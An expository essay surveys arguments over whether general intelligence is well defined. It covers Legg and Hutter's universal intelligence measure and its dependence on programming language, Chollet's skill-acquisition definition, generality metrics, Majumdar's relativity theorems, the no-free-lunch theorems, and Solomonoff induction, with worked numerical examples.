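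Flying is a better test, since it sometimes requires people to overrule an evolved sense. A pilot in thick cloud can't see the horizon, and the inner ear can't distinguish a steady banked turn from level flight. Untrained pilots who trust their sense of balance may spiral towards the ground while feeling level. With training, pilots learn to rely on their instruments instead. So although the sense of balance is specialised for life on the ground, people can learn when to ignore it.

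### One person or a whole society

Most of Hassabis's examples are things no individual did alone. Chess developed over centuries from an Indian game, and thousands of people worked on the 747. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his 2015 book, *The Secret of Our Success*, that humans owe their success far more to knowledge that societies accumulate than to individual cleverness. One of his cases is that of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian outback in 1861 after trying to live on a fern called nardoo without preparing it as the Yandruwandha people did. The only member of their party to survive there, John King, lived with the Yandruwandha until rescuers found him.

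Henrich also thinks population size matters. In a 2004 paper he argued that Tasmanians lost skills such as making bone tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, because a small group has fewer experts to copy. Krist Vaesen and colleagues replied in 2016 that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and cultural complexity. Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning more credit than Henrich does, and points to hunters who work out from faint tracks where an animal has gone.

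Culture may even improve a technology without anyone understanding it. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked chains of five people to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person could see some of their predecessor's attempts. The wheels got faster along the chains, but people's understanding of the physics didn't improve. This is some evidence against Deutsch's claim that people can't imitate complex new behaviour without understanding what its parts are for. However, he had in mind behaviour like making clothes or a campfire, which is far more complex than moving four weights.

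Deutsch agrees that culture was decisive, but for a different reason. He points out that people with brains like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years with almost no technical progress. He argues that if they had been using their ability to innovate, each innovation would have made further ones easier. He concludes that the human brain evolved to preserve culture and that prehistoric societies suppressed new ideas. There is little direct evidence of such suppression, and small, scattered populations could also explain the slow progress. Either way, the same kind of brain can produce both stone axes and aircraft, so what a society can do is a poor measure of what its members could learn.

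Whether this weakens Hassabis's case depends on whether we ask people to invent or to learn. Burke and Wills couldn't invent Yandruwandha cookery in time to save themselves, but a child of either man could have learned it by growing up among the Yandruwandha. Breadth of learning is the range of things someone can learn from a realistic amount of data, and teaching is one way people get data. So when an ordinary student learns calculus, that is evidence of the student's own breadth, even though mathematicians took generations to develop the subject. It is weaker evidence that any one person can learn everything people know. Nobody has time to become a surgeon, a concert pianist and a fluent speaker of every language, and some people may never manage even one of these.

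Relying on any list of human achievements is also a problem, because the list includes only skills that humans managed to acquire. The same would be true of a list for a species of very narrow learners. To find out how broad human learning is, we would also need to count the skills that people tried and failed to learn, and those that never occurred to anyone.

Machines have begun to reveal a few of these. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could tell men from women with high accuracy from photographs of the retina. Eye doctors had been looking at retinas since the 1850s and didn't know this was possible. They hadn't been trying to learn it, so the result doesn't prove they couldn't. But researchers could now test whether people can learn to do this, by showing them thousands of labelled photographs and then testing them on new ones.

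## The case that generality is relative to a range of tasks

To count the skills that people can and can't learn, we need to list the skills and decide how much each one matters. Chollet and Majumdar argue that generality itself depends on similar choices, and that it has degrees only once we have chosen a range of tasks and weighted each one. Asking whether humans are general without naming the tasks is then like asking whether a train passenger is moving without saying whether we mean relative to the track or to the seat.

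If generality is relative to a range of tasks, LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than they seem to. Humans may be able to learn only a tiny share of all possible functions, as LeCun says, and still learn a large share of the tasks that matter to them.

One could resist this view by finding a range of tasks and a set of weights that don't depend on anyone's choice. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the best-known attempt.

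### A score over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter condensed ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

They define an agent as anything that chooses actions, and an environment as anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it guesses right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time. If the coins strongly favour heads, an agent that notices can do better by guessing two.

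The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that some program can simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
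- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\sum$ means that we add up the results for all the environments in $E$.

An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand, and every further bit halves the weight.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests reward this preference, since the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though more complicated rules also fit the numbers. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions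 in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The test example is weak support for using the razor, since it shows only that the people who write the tests like simple patterns.

The measure ranks some systems in a sensible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it earns reward only in chess, and the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe. A simple learner that records which actions have earned reward after each observation gets a higher score, because this method helps at least a little in a great many environments.

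Legg and Hutter don't assume that humans would score well on their measure of intelligence. They call the human brain "quite specialised" because much of it processes signals from the human senses, and they wonder whether some machine-learning programs might score about as well. So if their measure succeeds, general intelligence is well defined, but nobody yet knows how much of it humans have.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so none can calculate $\Upsilon$ either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by testing agents on environments generated from random programs in BF, a tiny programming language. They had to choose a language, and that choice matters much more than it seems to.

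### Changing the language

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B. The environments have programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits in one programming language, and 3, 2 and 1 bits in another.

| Environment | Length in language 1 | Length in language 2 | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Y | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.1 | 0.9 |

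In language 1, the weights of X, Y and Z are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the scores are

$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0.1) = 0.5875,$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0.9) = 0.3375.$$

In language 2, A scores 0.2875 and B scores 0.6. By this measure, B is now more than twice as intelligent as A, although both agents behave exactly as before.

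Legg and Hutter stressed that a change of language adds at most a fixed number of bits to an environment's shortest description, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But even a small number matters, because each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so twenty extra bits would divide it by about a million.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) work out how bad the problem can get, with Hutter examining his own proposal. They consider AIXI, the ideal agent that earns the highest possible $\Upsilon$ in a given language. AIXI isn't computable, so nobody could build it, but we can still ask how it would score in a different language.

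Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. In one possible environment, an agent that goes left first gets no reward from then on, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward. Some languages describe this environment so briefly that it gets 99 per cent of the total weight. In such a language, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that doesn't go left first scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some language brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

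A poor choice of language does much less harm in Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences, where it adds at most a fixed number of mistakes because the learner sees the correct digit after every guess. By contrast, an agent that wrongly expects an action to be disastrous will never try it, so the agent may never discover its error.

A defender of the measure can reply that nobody would use a language designed around one absurd environment. Leike and Hutter agree that such languages are unnatural, but explain why it is hard to say what makes a language natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they can simulate one another, and found that the procedure never settles on a stable answer. Another idea is to accept only languages with short translators to and from some standard language, but then we have to choose the standard.

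Short translators don't exclude all the bad languages, either. In another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, we can choose any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions) and rig the language so that AIXI follows that policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. Running ordinary programs in the rigged language takes at most seven extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to include the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" is very short.

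The measure might still be useful in practice. If one agent outscored another whether the weights were based on Python, Java or any other language people use, few people would care that it could lose under a language nobody has designed. But people designed those languages for human purposes, so the weights would still depend on human choices.

Leike and Hutter prove that when the range includes all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. An agent that did would rank higher in any language, because the weights wouldn't matter. For any two agents that would act differently at some point, there is an environment that leads to that point, then gives the first agent full reward forever and the second nothing. Another environment does the opposite, so each agent wins somewhere and the weights decide which ranks higher overall.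 Over a narrower range, one agent can rank higher whatever the weights. For example, if the range covers only standard chess, fast chess and endgames, a strong chess program might beat a weak one in all of them.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet thinks that any measure of intelligence has to start from a scope, meaning a stated range of tasks, rather than a single absolute scale for all intelligence. He thinks the tasks relevant to humans are the only scope we can currently assess meaningfully. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a scope, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

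With slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{average}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{D_{T,C}}{R_T + X_{T,C}} \right].$$

$T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill we require on it, and $\omega_T$ is a weight for how much we value that skill. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. The other three quantities are proportions of the shortest program that performs the task at the required level. $R_T$ is how much of the information in that program the system had at the start (its priors), and $X_{T,C}$ is how much relevant information it took in during training (its experience). $D_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, or how much of the program would still be missing if we had both the system's initial knowledge and the shortest program that solves the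 training examples perfectly.

For example, suppose the shortest good program for a task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems each start with 100 of those bits. One system learns the task after taking in another 100 relevant bits, while the other needs 300. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both, the fraction in the formula is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.1) = 2 for the quick learner and 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1 for the slow one.

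This corrects for the advantage that Spanish speakers have in learning Portuguese, because their Spanish increases $R_T$, which lowers the score. A company also can't raise its system's score just by giving it more training data, because the extra data increases $X_{T,C}$.

To use Chollet's formula, somebody has to choose the scope, the required levels of skill and the weights, and he says that the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective. He also assumes a fixed programming language for measuring the length of programs. The choice of language matters less when the programs are long, because he uses proportions of their length instead of giving them a weight that halves with every bit.

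In practice, though, nobody can find the shortest programs that the formula requires. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) builds on Chollet's framework to propose the g-index, a score that people can compute.

Another worry is that intelligence may involve more than learning efficiently. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a written dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. After brain surgery in 1953, an American named Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. He could learn a much narrower range of things than before, yet few people would say that his intelligence had fallen as much.

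### How general are humans on Chollet's scale?

Chollet describes several levels of generalisation, which is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that has searched every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
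| Broad | Unforeseen situations across related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen |
| Extreme | New tasks that have only abstract features in common with old ones | Humans, and possibly other intelligent animals |

He thinks we should ask whether a situation is new to a system's developers as well as to the system, because developers can build in their own solutions. People today still generalise well by this stricter test, because they handle situations that humans never met during their evolution.

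Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the tasks within human experience. He admits that this is general only "in a limited sense", and he compares the mind with the body. Human bodies evolved for life on the African savannah, and people can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they could not survive in most of the universe. He says that human thought "follows strictly the same pattern", working well far beyond the problems that shaped it but not for most conceivable tasks.

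Some of his evidence comes from the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map. When there are only a few points, people can find nearly the shortest route by eye. When researchers asked people for the longest route instead, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. People are also good at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid shapes, and effectively unable to do it in four dimensions.

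These examples are better evidence than LeCun's count of functions, because a simple program succeeds at tasks where people fail. But they mainly show what people can do unaided. Anyone can learn the farthest-point rule in a minute and then apply it with a ruler, so failing to find long routes by eye is better evidence about the range of tasks people can do than about the range they can learn.

Chollet uses human cognition as his standard of generality while also calling it highly specialised, which Goldfeder and colleagues see as a contradiction. The two descriptions are compatible if we specify the range of tasks each refers to. A bus pass that works on every route in Leeds is general within Leeds and useless almost everywhere else. But Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint about the vocabulary is fair, because people who hear that a machine has "general intelligence" may not realise that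 the speaker means "general over the things humans do".

### Doing more and doing it evenly

When we say someone has good all-round ability, we may mean that they can do a lot or that they have no odd gaps. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure these separately in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Because any system with limited resources will fail at some level of difficulty, they call a system general if it succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some difficulty and fails beyond that. *Capability* is how much the system can do, and *generality* is how closely its successes and failures follow the difficulty of the tasks.

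*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives an earlier version of the metric that is easy to calculate. We group the tasks by difficulty and calculate the variance of the system's results at each level. If the system passes a proportion $p$ of the tasks at one level, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when it passes all of them or none. Generality is 1 divided by the average variance across levels. Suppose there are four tasks at each of three levels.

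| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Tasks passed | Average variance | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 8 | 0 | infinite |
| Q | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 8 | 0.208 | 4.8 |
| R | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 | 0 | infinite |

P and Q pass the same number of tasks, but P is more general because Q fails at some easy things while managing some hard ones. P and R are equally general, though P can do twice as much. A brick would also have infinite generality, since it fails every task at every level, so a generality score means little unless we also know the system's capability.

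Under this distinction, many of LeCun's examples, such as people's weakness at chess, show limited capability rather than low generality. If chess is a hard task, a general system of limited capability would also fail at it while succeeding at easier ones. People would show low generality if, like Q, they failed at tasks that are easy by some fair standard. Finding the longest route is a reasonable candidate, since such a simple rule beats people at it.

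The answer therefore depends on how we measure difficulty. If we re-sorted the tasks in the example so that the four tasks that Q fails counted as the hard ones, Q would be perfectly general. If P's two failures among the remaining tasks fell one at each level, P's generality would drop to 4.8, and the systems would have swapped places without either changing. Measuring difficulty by how often humans fail would make humans look general almost automatically. They would look much less general if we counted the steps a computer needs, because recognising a face takes an enormous number of steps and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes very few.

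### What Majumdar proves

Majumdar goes further than Chollet and tries to prove that generality can't be independent of the task distribution. He treats AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. To count as an AGI, the agent has to meet nine conditions, including doing well on most of the tasks, learning new ones quickly, benefiting from earlier tasks and coping with small changes. He concludes that a claim of AGI without a stated distribution is "not false but undefined".

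The theorem that he calls the relativity of generality supports this. Suppose an agent does well at one task and badly at another. It can qualify as an AGI under a distribution that contains only the first task, but not under one that contains only the second. The argument is sound in outline, but it follows almost immediately from his definition, which is already based on agents' results under a distribution. It therefore doesn't rule out a different definition. The theorem also shows that the definition does little by itself to guarantee breadth, because a system with a single skill meets the breadth condition if the distribution contains only tasks that use that skill.

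Another theorem, "No Distribution-Independent AGI", proves less than its title suggests. It shows that if we can choose any weights for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average we can give an agent is its score on its worst task, because we can put all the weight on that task. But if an agent scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on three tasks and the pass mark is 0.6, its average is above the pass mark whatever the weights are. Whether it passes still depends on which tasks are on the list, and Majumdar is right that adding one very hard task could make the agent fail.

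Leike and Hutter's result gives firmer support to the idea that rankings of agents are relative. They prove that no agent can outperform another in every computable environment, and their proof doesn't rely on Majumdar's definition of AGI.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop an agent from being an AGI, but his theorem requires the change to be larger than the failure rate that the breadth condition allows. If an agent may fail 5 per cent of tasks and actually fails 1 per cent, we would have to replace slightly more than 4 per cent of the distribution with tasks it fails. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at the limit. Majumdar also tries to prove that no agent can be robust to every kind of change. His robustness condition allows performance to fall on a small share of tasks, but he counts any fall as a violation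 in the proof, so it works only if the allowed share is zero.

The rest of his main results restate limits that apply much more widely. His bound on transfer is a 2017 result by Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky about the gap between a learner's performance on its training data and on new data. He also claims that no finite sample of tasks can settle whether an agent qualifies, which is a familiar problem in statistics. Testing an agent on a hundred tasks, for example, can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of 4.9 per cent from one of 5.1 per cent.

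His claim that no program can certify every AGI is an application of Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can determine for every program whether it behaves that way. The same limit applies to checking whether a program will ever print the letter q, so it isn't specific to intelligence. And if the list of tasks is finite and the budget limits the number of steps, an examiner could in principle check an agent by running it on every task.

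Majumdar infers that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks. This is too harsh, because the range of tasks can be clear without being spelled out. A driver who says a car is doing 60 miles an hour doesn't mention that the speed is relative to the road, but everyone knows it is. Similarly, a forecaster who expects machines to do every office job by 2035 has named the range of tasks well enough for us to check the prediction, and "every" makes the weights unnecessary. We do need the weights when someone says "most" or, like Hassabis, "pretty much any", because then we have to know which failures are acceptable.

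Majumdar also argues against defining AGI as the ability to learn any task from data. The argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, under which all learners do equally well on average across all possible problems.

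## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems prove that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Cullen Schaffer published one in 1994, and David Wolpert published the best-known version in 1996. Several people have since used the theorems to argue that general intelligence can't exist.

### Three bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the idea with an example. Every morning, before eating, you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only what it was like on earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences of outcomes. A prediction method specifies T or N for each of the seven possible sets of earlier results (none, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible methods.

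The table counts the mistakes that three of these methods make. They all predict T on the first morning and differ after that.

| History | Always T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. So each method has an error rate of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. The average is 1/2, the same as you would expect from tossing a coin.

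The other 125 methods have the same record. With any method, each pattern of right and wrong predictions comes from exactly one history. To get "right, wrong, right", for example, the oatmeal has to match your first prediction, differ from your second and match your third. Every method therefore produces each of the eight patterns once across the eight histories, and methods differ only in which history produces which pattern.

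### The general results

Wolpert's theorem is about sorting cases into classes. Suppose you predict whether oatmeal is tasty from its temperature, colour and smell, each of which has two possible values. That makes eight kinds of bowl and $2^8 = 256$ ways of labelling them as tasty or not. You have tried six kinds and disliked them all. Four labellings remain, because each of the two untried kinds may be tasty or not. Whatever you predict about those two kinds, you will be right about both under one labelling, right about one under two labellings, and wrong about both under the last. Your error rate, averaged over the four labellings, is again 1/2, even though you disliked every bowl you tried.

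The same holds for any finite number of kinds. If there are $m$ kinds of case, and $\text{err}(A, f)$ is the share of unseen cases that learner $A$ gets wrong when the true labelling is $f$, then

$$\frac{1}{2^m} \sum_{f} \text{err}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

for every learner $A$. Wolpert also covers cases where the labels are partly random. The theorem applies only to unseen cases, since a learner can do well on familiar ones by remembering them.

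Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a version that doesn't average over tasks in their 2014 textbook. For any learner that sees at most half as many examples as there are possible cases, there is a task on which its expected error is at least 1/4 but another learner makes no errors. The other learner can be one that gives the right answers to this task whatever data it sees. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for optimisation, which states that all search methods that meet certain conditions perform equally well on average over all possible search problems.

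### Counting every labelling equally

Wolpert's average gives every labelling the same weight. With those weights, the labels you have seen give no information about the rest. After six bad bowls, exactly half of the remaining labellings make the next kind tasty, and this would still be true after a thousand bad kinds. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a sequence of a million 1s. If all sequences are equally likely, the next digit is still as likely to be 0 as 1.

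R. Bharat Rao, Diana Gordon and William Spears pointed this out in 1995 and concluded that equal weights describe a universe in which learning is impossible. It isn't surprising that all learners do equally well there.

There is more than one neutral way to assign weights. We could give each of the eight oatmeal histories a weight of 1/8, or we could give each possible *number* of tasty mornings (zero, one, two or three) a weight of 1/4. Under the second method, TTT has a weight of 1/4, but TTN has only 1/12, because three histories with exactly two tasty mornings share the 1/4 equally. After two tasty mornings, a third is then three times as likely as a bad one, so you can learn from experience, which the 1/8 weights don't allow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians gave up long ago on the idea that logic determines which set of equal weights is correct.

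Wolpert claimed that anyone who prefers one method must assume something about the world, and that they can't justify this assumption by reasoning alone. He didn't claim that all methods work equally well in practice. He also argued that if we average over all the possible ways of weighting the labellings, the methods come out equal again, so equal weights are typical. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument makes the same assumption at a higher level, and that Wolpert still needs to justify it.

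I would side with them about the average, but the worst-case theorem survives the criticism because it doesn't need any weights.

 For every learner that works from data alone, there is some task that it fails and that another learner would manage.

### From the theorems to "no general intelligence"

In 2017 Chollet published an essay against the idea that machines could soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. He wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof. He reasoned that intelligence is a problem-solving method, and no such method beats chance across all possible problems, so intelligence must be specific to a particular kind of problem. On this view, humans are specialised in being human, much as octopuses are in being octopuses. The neuroscientist Blake Richards has also cited the theorems when calling AGI an incoherent idea,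 and Goldfeder and colleagues cite them to argue for specialisation.

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet the same year that the theorem averages over all possible worlds, nearly all of which are random, while our world is highly ordered. A mind that exploits this order can do well at a very wide range of real problems. He added that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, which is why humans have walked on the Moon.

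Yudkowsky is right that the average has little to do with human intelligence. On Wolpert's average, a physicist scores no better than an octopus or random guessing, so it can't show that humans are narrow. Chollet accepted much of this by 2019, when he wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the tasks relevant to our universe aren't spread evenly over all possible tasks.

But order in the world only helps a learner whose biases suit it. Scrambling the optic nerve, as LeCun imagines, would preserve every regularity in the picture, but he predicts that the person would see badly. So the order Yudkowsky points to makes broad learning possible, but it doesn't show that humans are broad learners. Chollet can still argue that how well any mind learns depends on how well its biases match its tasks, which is enough to rule out universality. To find out how broad human learning is, we need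 evidence about which tasks people's biases suit.

### Do different problems share a structure?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that data from very different fields tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. They conclude that one kind of network can learn in many fields.

They first compressed two datasets with bzip2, an ordinary compression program. The first, a set of Amazon reviews, shrank to 393 megabytes, counting the program needed to unpack it. After they shuffled the data, it shrank only to 837 megabytes. The second, a set of speech recordings, shrank to 8.36 gigabytes before shuffling and 9.69 gigabytes after. If all possible files of the original size were equally likely, the chance of getting one as compressible as the reviews would be less than 1 in $10^{1{,}292{,}913{,}987}$.

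Few people had thought that reviews were random strings, so the tests on predicting labels were more informative. A trained network can be used to compress labels, because the answers it rates as likely can be given shorter codes. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 yes/no labels, and a network is right 90 per cent of the time and always assigns 90 per cent probability to its answer. Listing the labels directly takes 100,000 bits, while encoding them with the network's predictions takes about 46,900. The saving is real if the network and the program for unpacking the labels fit into the remaining 53,100 bits. Goldblum and colleagues needed about 20,000 bits for the program, and kept their networks small by letting training adjust only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. They compressed the labels of most of the tables they tried and of two standard collections of small images.

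Goldblum and colleagues then took a network designed for pictures and gave it tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and whether people would click on a link. Each column became one pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The network was designed to use such connections, yet it still predicted well on rows it hadn't seen. They also used the small size of the compressed network to prove a limit on its error, which was close to the error they measured.

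This is some evidence that a learner can be specialised for one kind of data and still learn from another. It doesn't refute LeCun's prediction about the scrambled optic nerve, because predicting airline delays from a table is much easier than learning to see. A bias that doesn't suit the data may also reduce accuracy without preventing learning. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that methods based on decision trees still beat neural networks on medium-sized tables.

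The evidence about untrained language models is weaker than it first appears. Goldblum and colleagues randomly set the connections of GPT-2, an early language model, and had it produce strings of 0s and 1s. They measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 010101... has a complexity of 2. The table gives the average complexity of 100,000 strings of length 100 from each source.

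| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Random choice, all strings equally likely | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, smallest version | 98.00 |
| Untrained GPT-2 Large, a bigger version | 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest version | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2 Large | 46.34 |

With so many strings, the difference between the untrained models and random choice is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is only 0.36. Training lowered the average by between 37 and 52, so nearly all of GPT-2's preference for repetition came from its training text. Training may also explain why, in another of the paper's experiments, GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, because it had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

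Later work gives better evidence of a built-in preference. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that untrained networks for classifying short binary strings strongly favour simple rules, and that the networks generalise worse if their starting settings weaken this preference. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of wide networks with random connections compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute.

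Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether one learner could replace two specialised ones. They combined the outputs of a small image classifier, GoogLeNet, and a large one, ViT, and penalised reliance on the large one.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 (small dataset) | CIFAR-100 (small dataset) | ImageNet (large dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
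| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better classifier on two datasets and fell about three points short on the third. This counts against the idea that a broad learner must be mediocre at everything, although running both networks takes more computing power than running either one.

Choosing among specialised methods also takes little data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if you tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picked the one with the lowest error rate, there would be a 99 per cent chance that its error rate on new cases was within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. (The formula they cite gives a smaller gap, 2.4 points.) The calculation assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the test examples.

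They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to design learners. Ebtekar and colleagues object that "simple" has to mean simple relative to something. They add that past success with simple patterns is a reason to expect more of it only if we already trust the past as a guide.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method is the most thorough attempt to build a learner that favors simplicity. It starts with every program that predicts binary sequences, and gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$. After each digit, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that digit. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

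Suppose a 10-bit program always predicts 1, and a 25-bit program predicts 1 for the first thousand digits and 0 after that. The starting weights favour the short program by $2^{15}$, or 32,768, to 1. After a thousand 1s, both programs have been right every time, so the ratio hasn't changed. If these were the only two programs, Solomonoff's method would give another 1 a probability of about 0.99997, compared with 0.5 if the starting weights were equal.

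We can also work out how much worse the method can do than any one of its programs. We measure loss in bits, so that a predictor loses one bit if it gave probability 1/2 to what happened, two bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. Let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that some program with starting weight $w$ gave to the whole sequence $x$, and let $\xi(x)$ be the probability that Solomonoff's method gave to it. Because $\xi(x)$ is a sum in which $w\,\nu(x)$ is one of the terms,

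$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\nu(x), \quad \text{so} \quad \log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{\nu(x)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

The last term is the program's length, so the method loses at most 100 bits more than a 100-bit program does, however long the sequence is.

Solomonoff's method doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. It does well on sequences that short programs can predict, which are a tiny share of all sequences. The method isn't computable, and which programs count as short depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg adds that expecting only computable patterns is already an assumption, because nature may not be computable. He thinks comparing the method with its rivals is more promising. People can only build computable predictors, so a method that does nearly as well as all of them will succeed wherever any of them would.

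### Where could the first bias come from?

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that neither experience nor evolution could produce a preference for simple patterns from nothing, so we can't justify the preference just by saying that it has worked before or that evolution gave it to us.

They imagine an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number from 0 to 18. We observe that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and we want to know what it does to 0. Sixteen inputs are still open, with 19 possible outputs each, so $19^{16}$ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit what we have seen. For each of the 19 possible answers, exactly $19^{15}$ of these rules (about 15 quintillion) give that answer.

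Most people would guess 0, because they suspect that the rule leaves every number unchanged. Statisticians could defend this guess by arguing that we should choose from a small family of rules, because a large one is likely to contain a rule that fits by luck. The family $ax + b$, with arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18, has only 361 members and includes the rule that leaves numbers unchanged. But the rule $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ also fits all three observations, and it turns 0 into 9. It belongs to the family $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$, which also has 361 members, so we can't use size to choose between the two families.

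Having already seen a million rules that all left numbers unchanged would not help either, without some further bias. There are $19^{19}$ possible rules, and we can number them. The series of rules we see is then itself a function, from a rule's place in the series to its number. We know the first million values of this function and want the next one, which is the same kind of problem as before. Of the possible series that begin with those million rules, equally many continue with each of the $19^{19}$ rules.

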